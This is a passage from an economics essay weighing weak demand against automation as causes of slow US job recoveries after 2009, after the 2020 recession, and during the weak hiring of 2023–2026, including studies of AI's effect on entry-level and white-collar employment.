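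Automation could also fit the international record if American firms use the same machines differently. Graetz and Michaels mention research by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, who found that American multinationals gained more productivity from information technology than European ones did. An American insurer, for example, might install the same claims software as a German one but reorganise its office more thoroughly around it. Technology's effect on employment would then depend on management and labour rules as well as on what the machines can do.

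## Whether the jobs came back when demand recovered

A shop that lays off cashiers because customers have stopped spending should need cashiers again when the customers return. The same is true of a shop whose managers panicked and cut too many jobs. But if either shop has installed self-service checkouts in the meantime, those jobs will not come back, though the cashiers may find other work.

Total employment can recover without the same jobs coming back, so the recovery can support both explanations. Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job to software in 2009 and becomes a home care aide in 2014. People who blame weak demand can point out that total employment recovered, and people who blame automation can point out that the bookkeeping job did not return. American employment followed much the same pattern between 2010 and 2019.

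### The long recovery of 2010–2019

By May 2014, employers had added back the 8.7 million jobs lost after January 2008, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment highest since January 2008* (2014). Revised figures in the bureau's *CES employment recovers in 2014* put the recovery in April, 75 months after the peak, making it the longest jobs recovery since the payroll count began. In the Los Angeles Times' *Economy has recovered 8.7 million jobs lost in Great Recession* (2014), Heidi Shierholz estimated that the economy was still about 6.9 million jobs short because the adult population had grown.

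Hiring continued for another five years. By mid-2019, there were 13.0 million more jobs than at the 2008 peak, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Day 2019 Fast Facts* (2019). *Job market remains tight in 2019* (Edwards and Smith, 2020) covers the figures for the end of that year.

| | Before the recession | Worst point | End of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
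| Share of people aged 25–54 with a job | about 80% | about 75% | 80.4% |
| Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | 63.3% | 58.2% | 61.0% |

When unemployment fell to 3.5%, its lowest since 1969, inflation was still below the Federal Reserve's 2% target. This is evidence against the view some held in 2011 that millions of the unemployed lacked the skills employers wanted. If that had been true, firms would have run out of suitable applicants and bid up wages and prices long before unemployment fell that low.

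The length of the recovery is less useful for deciding between weak demand and automation. Spending grew slowly, so the weak-demand explanation predicts slow hiring. Gordon and Sayed add that firms laid off too many people in 2009 and rehired them only gradually. But the automation explanation also predicts a long delay, because former clerks and machine operators need time to move into other occupations.

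### Which jobs returned

By the end of 2014, when total payrolls had recovered, some industries had regained hardly any of the jobs they had lost.

| Industry | Share of lost jobs regained by the end of 2014 |
|---|---|
| Leisure and hospitality | More than 300% |
| Retail | 94% |
| Wholesale | Almost 75% |
| Finance | 52% |
| Construction | 37% |
| Manufacturing | 29% |
| Information | 26% |
| Government | About 10% |

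The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts each industry's losses from its own peak, which for manufacturing was August 2004, so the slump caused only some of the losses. The industries at the bottom of the table had different problems from one another. Newspapers and book publishers, which belong to the information industry, were losing business to the internet. Builders had too few customers after the housing bust, and state and local governments had less tax revenue. Retail doesn't fit the automation explanation well, since shop work counts as routine and yet nearly all the lost jobs came back.

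Employment data by occupation give more support to the automation explanation. Jaimovich and Siu find that per-capita employment in routine occupations fell by 11.8% during the 2007–09 recession and had fallen another 3.9% by December 2017.

Routine employment per head fell by 3.9% between June 2009 and December 2017, but the adult population grew by almost 9%, so the number of routine jobs rose by about 4%. Total employment rose by about 10%. Employers did create routine jobs again, but too few to keep up with population growth. The new jobs may also have been quite different from the old ones, since Jaimovich and Siu's broad definition of routine work includes truck drivers as well as typists.

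### An older population

Employment per head also falls when the population ages, even if every employer hires as before. *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (Abraham and Kearney, 2020) gives the figures needed to calculate this effect. The last two columns below show how many of every 1,000 adults would have a job if people of each age were as likely to work as in 1999.

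| Age | Share with a job, 1999 | Share of adults, 1999 | Share of adults, 2018 | Workers per 1,000 adults, 1999 | Workers per 1,000 adults, with the ages of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 59.0% | 16.4% | 14.7% | 97 | 87 |
| 25–54 | 81.4% | 56.9% | 49.0% | 463 | 399 |
| 55–64 | 57.7% | 11.1% | 16.3% | 64 | 94 |
| 65 and over | 11.9% | 15.6% | 19.9% | 19 | 24 |
| All | 64.3% | 100% | 100% | 643 | 604 |

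In 1999 most of the baby boomers were between 35 and 53, when people are most likely to work. By 2018 many had retired. That change alone would have lowered the employment rate from 64.3% to 60.4%, its actual level in 2018.

The match is partly a coincidence, because other changes cancelled out. Abraham and Kearney find that lower employment among people under 55 took another 2.7 points off the overall rate. Higher employment among people over 55 added 1.6 points, and the growth of these older groups as their employment rose added another 1.0. About three-fifths of the loss among people under 55 came from those under 25, mostly students who no longer worked while studying. Neither automation nor weak demand obviously explains that decline.

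Ageing lowered the employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points a year, or about 2.6 points over the 13 years from the pre-recession peak to the end of 2019. That is slightly more than the rate's entire fall over the period, from 63.3% to 61.0%. Consistent with this, the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54 had fully recovered by the end of 2019.

From June 2009 to the end of 2017, ageing alone would have lowered employment per head by about 1.7 percentage points, or 3%. If it affected routine and other jobs equally, it explains roughly three-quarters of the further 3.9% fall in routine employment per head in Jaimovich and Siu's figure. On that assumption, routine employment among people of a given age stopped falling soon after the recession. But it did not regain the 11.8% it had lost, and that lack of recovery is the best evidence for automation in the decade's employment figures.

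Ageing is too slow to explain why employment kept falling just after the recession. The employment rate dropped from about 59.4% in June 2009 to 58.2% in November 2010, and ageing accounts for perhaps 0.3 of those 1.2 points. Ageing has become more important since. Changes in the age mix account for 0.55 points of the 0.80-point fall in labour force participation between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Employ America's *The labor force participation decline is mostly aging and elderly retirement*.

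Comparing 2019 with 1999 gives less support to the weak-demand explanation. Among people aged 25 to 54, 81.4% had jobs in 1999, one percentage point more than at the end of 2019. The rate for women rose slightly over that period, from 74.1% to 74.3%, but the rate for men fell from 89.0% to 86.6%, even though unemployment was lower in 2019 than in 1999. Among the causes whose effects they could measure, Abraham and Kearney attribute the decline within age groups mainly to Chinese imports and robots. They warn that the causes interact. For example, fewer of the people who lost work to imports might have left the labour force if disability benefits had not been available.

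### When women's employment stopped rising

A recovery can also look slower because the underlying trend has changed. Suppose a recession pushes women's employment rate three points below its trend, and the gap then closes by half a point a year. If the trend itself rises by one point a year, the rate climbs by 1.5 points a year and returns to its old level in two years. If the trend is flat, the same recovery takes six years, even though employers behave no differently.

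In *Women, Wealth Effects, and Slow Recoveries*, Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) argue that job recoveries in the United States slowed mainly because women's employment, after rising quickly for decades, levelled off as it approached men's. The slowdown comes entirely from women's employment. Men's employment did not recover noticeably faster in the 1970s than it has since.

Continued growth in women's employment would have helped total employment recover faster only if the women taking jobs had not displaced an equal number of men. Fukui and colleagues compared states to see how far women's entry into work crowded men out, and found that the effect was small.

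State comparisons can miss nationwide effects, so the three economists built a model of the national economy that includes unpaid work at home. In most models, a second income makes a household richer, and the husband responds by working less. But a woman who takes a job gives up time for cooking and child care, so the household gains less than her pay and the husband has less reason to cut back. Using a version of the model that matches the small effect found in the state comparisons, they conclude that the levelling-off of women's employment explains 60–75% of the slowdown in recent recoveries.

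That leaves between a quarter and two-fifths for automation, restructuring and weak demand to explain. An economy that gains fewer workers can't expand as fast, which would also help explain the slower output growth that Galí and colleagues found after 1990.

The result is a particular problem for explanations based on robots or cheaper firing, which should have made men's employment slower to return. Men hold most machine-operating and assembly jobs, and they belonged to unions more often than women did. Jaimovich and Siu's counterfactual has a related weakness. The old recoveries it copies took place while women were moving into offices and shops, which may explain some of the speed attributed to routine jobs.

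Automation could still partly explain the weak job growth if it helped stop the rise in women's employment. Women did most of the secretarial and clerical work that computers took over. Fukui and colleagues treat the levelling-off as the natural end of a long catch-up with men, but women's employment might have risen further if offices had kept hiring typists.

### Lasting losses in the hardest-hit places

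A temporary fall in spending can reduce employment for much longer than the slump itself, an effect economists call hysteresis. The shop in the opening example rehires as soon as its customers come back, but in practice a cashier who has been out of work for three years may have lost touch with employers, retired early or stopped looking.

Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, tested whether the recession had a lasting effect on employment, using administrative records that follow the same people over time. He compared people from areas where unemployment had risen by different amounts between 2007 and 2009. For each extra percentage point that unemployment had risen in their area, people of working age were more than 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015, six years after the recession ended.

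Older people and people with low earnings lost the most. The damage usually began with a layoff, but Yagan also found that among people caught up in mass layoffs, those in hard-hit areas fared worse than those elsewhere. This suggests that conditions after the layoff mattered as well as the layoff itself.

Yagan then applied the local estimate to the whole country and attributed over half of the age-adjusted fall in employment between 2007 and 2015 to the recession's lasting effect. The calculation assumes that the nation responds to a shock as a local area does, which comparing areas cannot confirm. The data also stop in 2015, and employment among people aged 25 to 54 rose a good deal over the next four years, so some of the job loss that looked permanent in 2015 may only have been slow to reverse.

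Graduates also suffered lasting employment losses. Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, found that the recession's long-run cumulative effect on their employment was more than twice as large as its immediate effect. They were starting their careers and had the education employers wanted, so their losses are hard to attribute to software that replaced routine workers.

Hysteresis makes it harder to identify the cause by checking whether jobs came back when demand recovered. If weak demand can do lasting damage, a job still missing in 2015 could have been lost to either weak demand or automation. Hershbein and Kahn found that employers in hard-hit cities were still asking for higher skills that year, and a person who could not meet those requirements would look the same in Yagan's data as one who had become discouraged.

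Brad Hershbein and Bryan Stuart studied all five American recessions from 1973 to 2009 and found that areas where employment fell 10% more than elsewhere still had 11% less employment nearly a decade after the recession ended (American Economic Association, *The distributional consequences of recessions*, 2024). Previous studies had found that local employment rates recovered fully, but they show that the usual statistical method exaggerates recovery when the data cover only a few decades.

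Hard-hit areas also fell behind after the recessions of the 1970s, before most offices had computers, and the losses were spread across industries. So automation is not needed to explain why such areas stayed behind after 2009. Because lasting local damage also followed those earlier recessions, it cannot explain why national recoveries changed around 1990, unless it became more severe. The study compares areas with one another, so its results are also consistent with a full national recovery in which the places hit less hard gained the most.

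The areas lost people mainly because fewer moved in, especially young people, rather than because residents left. This made the local population older, so part of the lasting fall in employment rates may again reflect ageing, in this case caused by the recession itself.

### The recession of 2020

In the pandemic, economists could make their predictions before the recovery began. In March 2020, Brookings' *The robots are ready as the COVID-19 recession spreads* warned that any recession was likely to bring a "spike in labor-replacing automation". David Autor had doubted in 2013 that computers explained the weak job figures, but by 2020 he was more worried. In *The nature of work after the COVID crisis*, Autor and Reynolds (2020) expected "forced automation" to be one of four changes that would leave too few jobs for low-wage workers.

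*“Forced Automation” by COVID-19?* (2020), a discussion paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, described most of the lost jobs as likely to return but singled out automatable jobs that people could not do from home or that carried a high risk of infection. Repeating the analysis for the 2007–09 recession suggested that losses of automatable jobs could become permanent during the recovery.

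Employers cut 20.5 million jobs in April 2020 alone and unemployment reached 14.7%, according to MIT News. By the summer of 2022, about 28 months after the peak, payrolls had regained their old level and unemployment was again close to 3.5%. After 2008, it took 75 months to regain fewer than half as many jobs. Any automation during the pandemic did not delay the recovery of total employment.

Jobs came back after the 2020 recession, as the weak-demand explanation predicts when spending recovers quickly. Congress ensured a quick recovery in spending by approving about $5 trillion of support in 2020 and 2021, compared with a stimulus package of about $800 billion in 2009. Households received cheques and larger unemployment benefits, so many could spend more once shops reopened.

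But the two recessions differ in too many ways to credit the faster recovery to spending alone. Of the roughly 23 million people who were unemployed in April 2020, about 18 million expected their employer to call them back. They did not have to search for a new job, and their employers did not have to find and train new staff. The government also lent small firms hundreds of billions of dollars and wrote off most of the loans if the firms kept paying their workers. A company has little reason to replace its clerks with software while the government is paying it to keep them. This support may therefore have prevented some of the automation that economists had predicted. If so, the quick recovery is not evidence that the prediction was wrong about an ordinary recession.

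The pandemic recession also left no failing banks or housing bust to repair. Restaurants and hotels had lost customers because of the virus and the lockdowns, and many got them back when the restrictions ended. But leisure and hospitality still had over a million fewer jobs than before the pandemic when total payrolls recovered. Waiters and hotel cleaners do mostly non-routine manual work, which Jaimovich and Siu expect to return soon after a recession. Many of these workers had moved to better-paid jobs, and employers were struggling to fill vacancies, so a shortage of workers explains the gap better than automation does.

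Only some routine occupations recovered. There were more drivers and warehouse workers than before the pandemic because people ordered more goods online. But office and administrative support, which includes secretaries and clerks, still employed fewer people in 2022 than in 2019. Those jobs had not come back despite a boom in spending and the lowest unemployment in half a century, as the automation explanation predicts. However, clerical work had been shrinking for decades, and offices needed fewer receptionists and mail clerks when more people worked from home, so the recession may have sped up the decline without any new technology.

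## Weak hiring without a banking crisis: AI and the reversal of pandemic over-hiring

After payrolls regained their pre-pandemic level in the summer of 2022, hiring slowed, and for much of 2025 job growth almost stopped even though output kept growing. The slowdown did not follow a recession, so this was not strictly a jobless recovery. There was no banking crisis either. Silicon Valley Bank and two other large regional banks failed in the spring of 2023, but regulators protected their depositors and lending did not collapse as it had in 2008.

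The main explanations for the weak hiring are artificial intelligence (AI), the reversal of pandemic over-hiring, higher interest rates, and a labour force that has nearly stopped growing. In their simplest forms, they should have different effects.

| Explanation | Productivity | Wages | Where hiring is weakest | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Speeds up where firms use AI most | Slow in jobs AI can do | Jobs AI can do | Starts after late 2022 and builds up |
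| Pandemic over-hiring | Rises while firms shrink, then grows at its old pace | Slow at overstaffed firms | Firms that grew most in 2020–22 | Starts in 2022 and fades |
| Higher interest rates | Little change, or slower | Slow in general | Construction and firms that need to borrow | Starts in 2022 and eases when rates fall |
| Slower labour force growth | No direct effect | Speed up, because workers are scarce | Industries that employ many immigrants | Gradual from ageing, sharper from 2025 |

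### Few hires and few layoffs

US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026 and unemployment was 4.0%, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). Forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000 jobs. A monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026), so both the fall and the shortfall from the forecast could be noise.

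The average over a year is more reliable. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) gives an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month for the 12 months before November. A month earlier, the same average was 48,000. The average rose largely because it no longer included October 2025, when government payrolls fell by 153,000.

The comparison with 2009, when Bernanke described the same combination of rising output and weak employment, shows how much milder the recent episode is.

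| | Autumn 2009 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth in the third quarter, annual rate | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Growth in output per hour, annual rate | 5.5% (since the start of the year) | 3.6% (third quarter) |
| Monthly change in payrolls | −220,000 | +67,000 (12-month average) |
| Unemployment rate | 10% | 4.0% |

The output figure for 2026 comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which gives growth of 2.2% for the quarter before. Growth has been uneven, and was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

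Quarterly productivity figures also vary a lot. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the quarterly rate in the table, but growth over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Bureau may revise the quarterly figure upwards, because the estimate of output growth was still 3.4% when it published the figure. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten calculates a faster rate of 2.7% a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. That starting point raises the result, because productivity had fallen in 2022. Over the whole business cycle, the Bureau puts growth at 2.2% a year, still about twice the rate that Gordon and Sayed found for the 2010s.

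Employers are laying off few people, but those without jobs are struggling to find work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports 5.4 million hires in September, or 3.4% of employment, and 1.6 million layoffs, or 1%. In early November, new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest level on record. In October, 27.6% of the unemployed had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks.

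### How many new jobs the economy needs

Unemployment stays level when the number of people with jobs grows as fast as the labour force. Economists call the job growth this requires the break-even rate. Per month, it is roughly:

break-even job growth = (growth in adult population × participation rate + adult population × change in participation rate) × (1 − unemployment rate)

The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Immigration adds to the adult population, and retirements lower participation. In October 2026 the United States had 275.7 million adults, 128,000 more than a month earlier, and a participation rate of 61.9%. With unemployment at 4%, the formula gives these results:

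| Growth in adult population per month | Change in participation per year | Break-even job growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | None | 152,000 |
| 128,000 | None | 76,000 |
| 128,000 | −0.2 points | 32,000 |
| 128,000 | −0.55 points | −45,000 |

The top row assumes population growth at twice its October pace, and its result is close to the 150,000 jobs a month that Bernanke thought necessary in 2003. The −0.2 points is about how much ageing lowered the employment rate each year in the 2010s. The −0.55 points is Employ America's estimate of the effect of ageing on participation in the year to July 2026. If that estimate is right and nothing else raises participation, payrolls can shrink without any rise in unemployment.

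Published estimates cover a similar range. *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a break-even rate of about 50,000 from Morgan Stanley. Federal Reserve economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos think labour force growth could be close to zero from 2026, which would put the break-even rate near zero too. The Congressional Budget Office seems to assume more labour force growth, since it expects 31,000 new jobs a month in 2027 but still an unemployment rate of 4.5%.

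Recent experience suggests that little job growth is needed to keep unemployment from rising. Payrolls grew by well under 100,000 a month in the year to November 2026, and unemployment still fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over that year, while the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million. By this count, slightly fewer people had work at the end of the year than at the start. Some of the decline may be statistical, because the Bureau adopts new population estimates each January and does not normally revise earlier months.

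It is unlikely that the labour force shrank mainly because people gave up looking for work, as many did in 2009. In October the Bureau counted only 448,000 people who wanted a job but had stopped looking because they thought there was none for them. Even if all of them had given up within the past year, they would account for less than half of the decline.

Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November figures "awesomely strong" because he thought employers wanted staff and could not find them, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called them "shockingly weak". Wage growth is more consistent with Long's view. Employers competing for scarce workers should have to offer more, yet hourly pay rose by only 3.0% over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021 and less than inflation of 3.7%. Demand for workers has apparently slowed at least as much as their supply.

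A shortage of workers also cannot explain how output kept growing. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculated that two years of 2.3% growth should have produced about 155,000 jobs a month instead of 48,000, and he mainly blames the reversal of immigration policy. With payrolls of about 159 million, 155,000 jobs a month is growth of 1.2% a year, which implies that output per worker would grow by about 1.1% a year, as output per hour did in the 2010s. With only 48,000 new jobs a month, output per worker must have grown by almost 2% a year. Scarce labour may have pushed firms to use their staff better, but it does not explain how they did so.

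### Over-hiring and higher interest rates

Many companies, especially in technology, assumed the pandemic boom in online business would last. Meta, which owns Facebook, had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 and 87,000 in September 2022. It laid off 11,000 in November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so layoffs like these cannot be due to generative AI. They resemble the job cuts at overgrown firms described in the restructuring explanation, although rising interest rates and a slowdown in one industry triggered them, rather than a national recession.

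Over-hiring also explains why firms might hire few people without dismissing many. A company with too many staff can choose not to replace those who leave, but only until the surplus is gone. A firm that has 120 employees, needs 100 and loses 1.5% of its staff each month would reach the right size in about a year if it hired nobody. Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 is therefore a good explanation for weak hiring in 2023, a weaker one for 2024, and a poor one for 2026, unless firms had far more surplus staff than in this example or were very slow to notice it.

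Higher interest rates lasted longer. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still cites elevated rates and inflation as reasons for employers' caution at the end of 2026. This explanation also attributes weak hiring to weak demand, but without damaged banks. However, weak demand should also reduce output, which grew by 4.3% in the third quarter.

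The type of growth may explain part of this difficulty. Goldman Sachs estimates that spending on AI drove more than half of the growth in business investment in the first three quarters of 2026. A data centre needs few people to run it once it is built. Morgan Stanley thinks the AI boom mostly supports spending by richer households, while people on low and middle incomes are cutting back. Restaurants and shops could then have slow sales even though total output looks healthy. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November. On this account, AI contributes to jobless growth without replacing workers, because the boom raises output in a part of the economy that employs few people.

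### White-collar jobs below their old trend

If AI is causing the weak hiring, office workers should be the first to lose jobs, because current systems mainly read, write and program. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study of white-collar employment that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research organisation, published in November 2026 with RAISE US, which helps workers prepare for AI.

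The researchers took the growth path of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019, extended it to the present, and compared it with the actual number of jobs:

missing jobs = 33.4 million on the old path − 31.9 million actual jobs = 1.5 million

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That decline accounts for less than half of the white-collar shortfall from the earlier growth trend, and the rest is jobs that were never created. The researchers conclude that employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

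The estimate is reliable only if the earlier trend is still a good guide. The labour force grew a lot between 2005 and 2019 but has recently almost stopped growing, so almost any occupation would now fall short of its earlier trend. However, a shortage of workers would have held back other industries too, and those industries grew.

The researchers say that AI may not explain the whole gap, and name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Over-hiring alone should have had a limited effect. Suppose a firm's trend would have brought it from 100 employees in 2022 to 105 in 2026, but it hired too many people and had 104 in 2022. Correcting the mistake would bring it back to its trend of 105 by 2026. If it has only 101, something else must explain the missing four. Firms might have cut too far, as Gordon and Sayed think they did in 2009, or higher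 interest rates might have made expansion less attractive.

The date of the peak counts against the AI explanation. By April 2023 ChatGPT had been available for five months, and few companies had reorganised their office work around it. More recent figures are mixed. Professional and business services, which include law firms, consultancies and software developers, have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025, while AI improved quickly. But the category also covers security guards, cleaners and temporary staff, so the increase may be weak evidence about office work. The information industry, which includes publishing and telecoms, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October 2026.

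The study also found that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This difference suggests that AI played a part, though the same industries did much of the pandemic hiring, and the average includes those boom years. RAISE US has financial backing from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Whiteboard Advisors, and these companies benefit if employers believe that AI can do office work.

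Productivity in information, finance and professional services, the three industries usually thought to use AI most, has changed as the AI explanation predicts. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports calculations for these industries by Eric Basmajian of EPB Research.

| Growth in output per worker, per year | 2005–22 | Since the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
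| Information, finance and professional services | 2.2% | about 5% |
| Rest of the private economy | 0.9% | 1.4% |

These three industries produce about a quarter of private output, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the acceleration. Productivity surged this time where firms had the most use for the new technology, whereas in 2009 it surged where sales had collapsed. This is better evidence for automation than anything in the productivity data after the financial crisis.

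The evidence that AI is weakening hiring is still not conclusive, because technology companies also had the most surplus staff to shed. In the information industry, output rose by 35% between the end of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026 while employment fell by 10%. Output per job rose by half, but it is only 19% above its previous trend because productivity was already growing fast. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* dates the start of the American improvement to 2022, when interest rates rose. He also found that the improvement hardly appears in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where firms can buy the same AI systems. Graetz and Michaels's comparison of recoveries raised the same problem for explanations based on earlier technology.

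### Young workers at the same firm

Comparing jobs within a firm is one way to separate the effect of AI on hiring from the effects of interest rates and over-hiring. Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of *Race Against the Machine*, made this comparison with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do.

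For workers aged 22 to 25, they estimated an equation of this form:

log of expected employment = usual size of this group at this firm + change common to the whole firm this month + change specific to this exposure group this month

Suppose higher interest rates lead a software company to employ 10% fewer young people in every type of job. The firm-wide term accounts for the whole reduction, so the estimated effect of AI exposure is zero. If the company instead cuts its young programmers by 20% and its other young staff by 5%, the AI exposure term captures the difference. The firm-wide term also accounts for the reversal of over-hiring if it cuts young staff in every type of job by the same percentage.

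In the November 2025 version of the study, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to the least exposed. JBizNews' *New Grads Face The Tightest Entry-Level Labor Market In Years* gives 13%, the figure in the first version, and adds that employment of junior software developers fell about 20% while that of older workers in comparable positions rose.

The comparison does not account for over-hiring specific to one occupation. If companies hired too many young programmers in 2021 but the right number of young receptionists, the later correction would appear as an effect of AI exposure. Interest rates may also affect programmers more, since new software often takes years to earn back its cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without technology companies and without computer occupations. The decline remained, so the bust in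 the technology industry is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The age pattern shows that firms stopped recruiting for exposed jobs, but not why. A worker leaves the 22–25 group on turning 26, so a firm that stops hiring programmers for any reason soon has fewer young ones, while the number of older ones holds up. Firms may have stopped because AI could do a beginner's work, because they expected it to soon, or because they already had enough programmers. Part of the 16% relative decline could also come from growth in less exposed occupations, so it does not measure how many jobs were lost.

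More reassuringly, in October 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI and changes in employment. When it began this work a year earlier, it measured how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared, using an index like the one Chodorow-Reich and Wieland applied to industries. The mix had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had stayed about the same.

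The Yale Budget Lab deals with over-hiring and interest rates by looking at when changes began, instead of making comparisons within firms. It found that the mix of jobs in the information, finance and professional services industries was already shifting in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have started those shifts. This is a reason not to blame AI for everything that has happened since 2022, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect later, because a trend that began with pandemic hiring could have continued for a different reason.

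The two findings are compatible. Suppose young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers. A 16% fall in their number would reduce total employment by about 0.3%, which would be hard to detect in a household survey and would hardly move an index of the whole economy. Stanford's payroll records are large enough to show a change in a small group, while Yale's data are better for judging whether AI has transformed the labour market. AI probably has not done so yet, but it may well have made it harder for some graduates to get a first job. CareerForce, Minnesota's public careers service, notes that studies of AI and employment have reached different conclusions, and that several other economic factors affect recent graduates.

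Unlike Yale, Goldman Sachs found a link between AI and weaker employment. Its economists reported in October 2026 that employment had grown more slowly, and unemployment was higher, in non-manufacturing industries that rely more on AI. The effect seems small. Goldman estimated in another note that employment in the most exposed industries was about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months. Even if the shortfall had been that large every month since April 2023, it would total about 430,000 jobs, less than a third of the gap that Burning Glass and RAISE US measured.

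### Employers who blame AI

Employers increasingly mention AI when they announce layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted 120,136 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first nine months of 2026. AI was the most common stated reason, accounting for about 21% of all announced cuts.

At September's rate of 1.6 million a month, American employers would have laid off about 14 million people over those nine months. The announced job cuts blamed on AI equal less than 1% of that total. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that such an effect was not visible in the labour data.

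Companies also have reasons to blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. Investors would rather hear that software has made a firm more efficient than that the firm hired too many people or lost customers. Caves and Krepps found that announcements of job cuts usually lowered share prices, so managers have an incentive to find a flattering explanation. Some firms may also be cutting staff to help pay for AI equipment, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs even though it does none of the workers' tasks.

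Announcements could also miss much of AI's effect. A company that decides not to replace a departing clerk has nothing to announce, and low hiring has been the main feature of these years. Challenger's count is therefore a poor guide, since it could overstate or understate the effect. It would be better to follow firms that blame AI for job cuts and check whether their output holds up and whether they later hire people for the same tasks.

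### Whether the larger losses will wait for a recession

Goldman Sachs argues that AI's main effect on employment is still to come. In October 2025 its economists David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei predicted that the full effect might not appear until a recession. A year later their colleague Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition. He found that automation disrupts employment much more when the economy slows than when it is healthy, when the disruption is small. In its outlook for 2027, Goldman forecasts another year of few hires and few layoffs, with output growing 2.4% and no recession. It expects AI to displace more workers in later years.

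The forecast is based on the history of routine jobs, whose share of employment has fallen mainly in recessions and has not recovered. But a falling share does not always mean lasting job losses. Routine employment per head recovered quickly after the 1982 recession, when other kinds of work were growing faster, and total employment recovered quickly after 2020. The evidence that recessions speed up automation is also mixed, with some support from American cities but little from Western Europe.

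Sceptics doubt that the delayed job losses will come. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects AI to reduce the core work in many office jobs while the work of checking and supervising it grows. If he is right, employers would have few redundant workers to dismiss in a recession.

The political writer Richard Hanania is also sceptical, but one of his reasons could support Goldman. He suggests that managers keep staff whom AI could replace because they like having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame, or would feel guilty about cutting jobs. Caves and Krepps described similar motives for surplus office staff in the 1980s. In the restructuring explanation, a slump forces managers to cut such staff. AI could therefore be creating surplus staff now, even at firms that have hardly hired, by reducing the work existing employees have to do. The low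 layoff rate fits this idea, but it would also be low if employers needed everyone they have.

The cause of the next recession will affect how economists can test the forecast. Capital Economics, a research firm, wrote in November 2026 that the boom in AI shares was in its final stages. If a collapse in AI investment caused the recession, orders for servers and data centres would fall, and shareholders would lose wealth and spend less. Companies under pressure might also turn to the AI systems they already had. Weak demand and automation would then cut jobs in many of the same firms at once.
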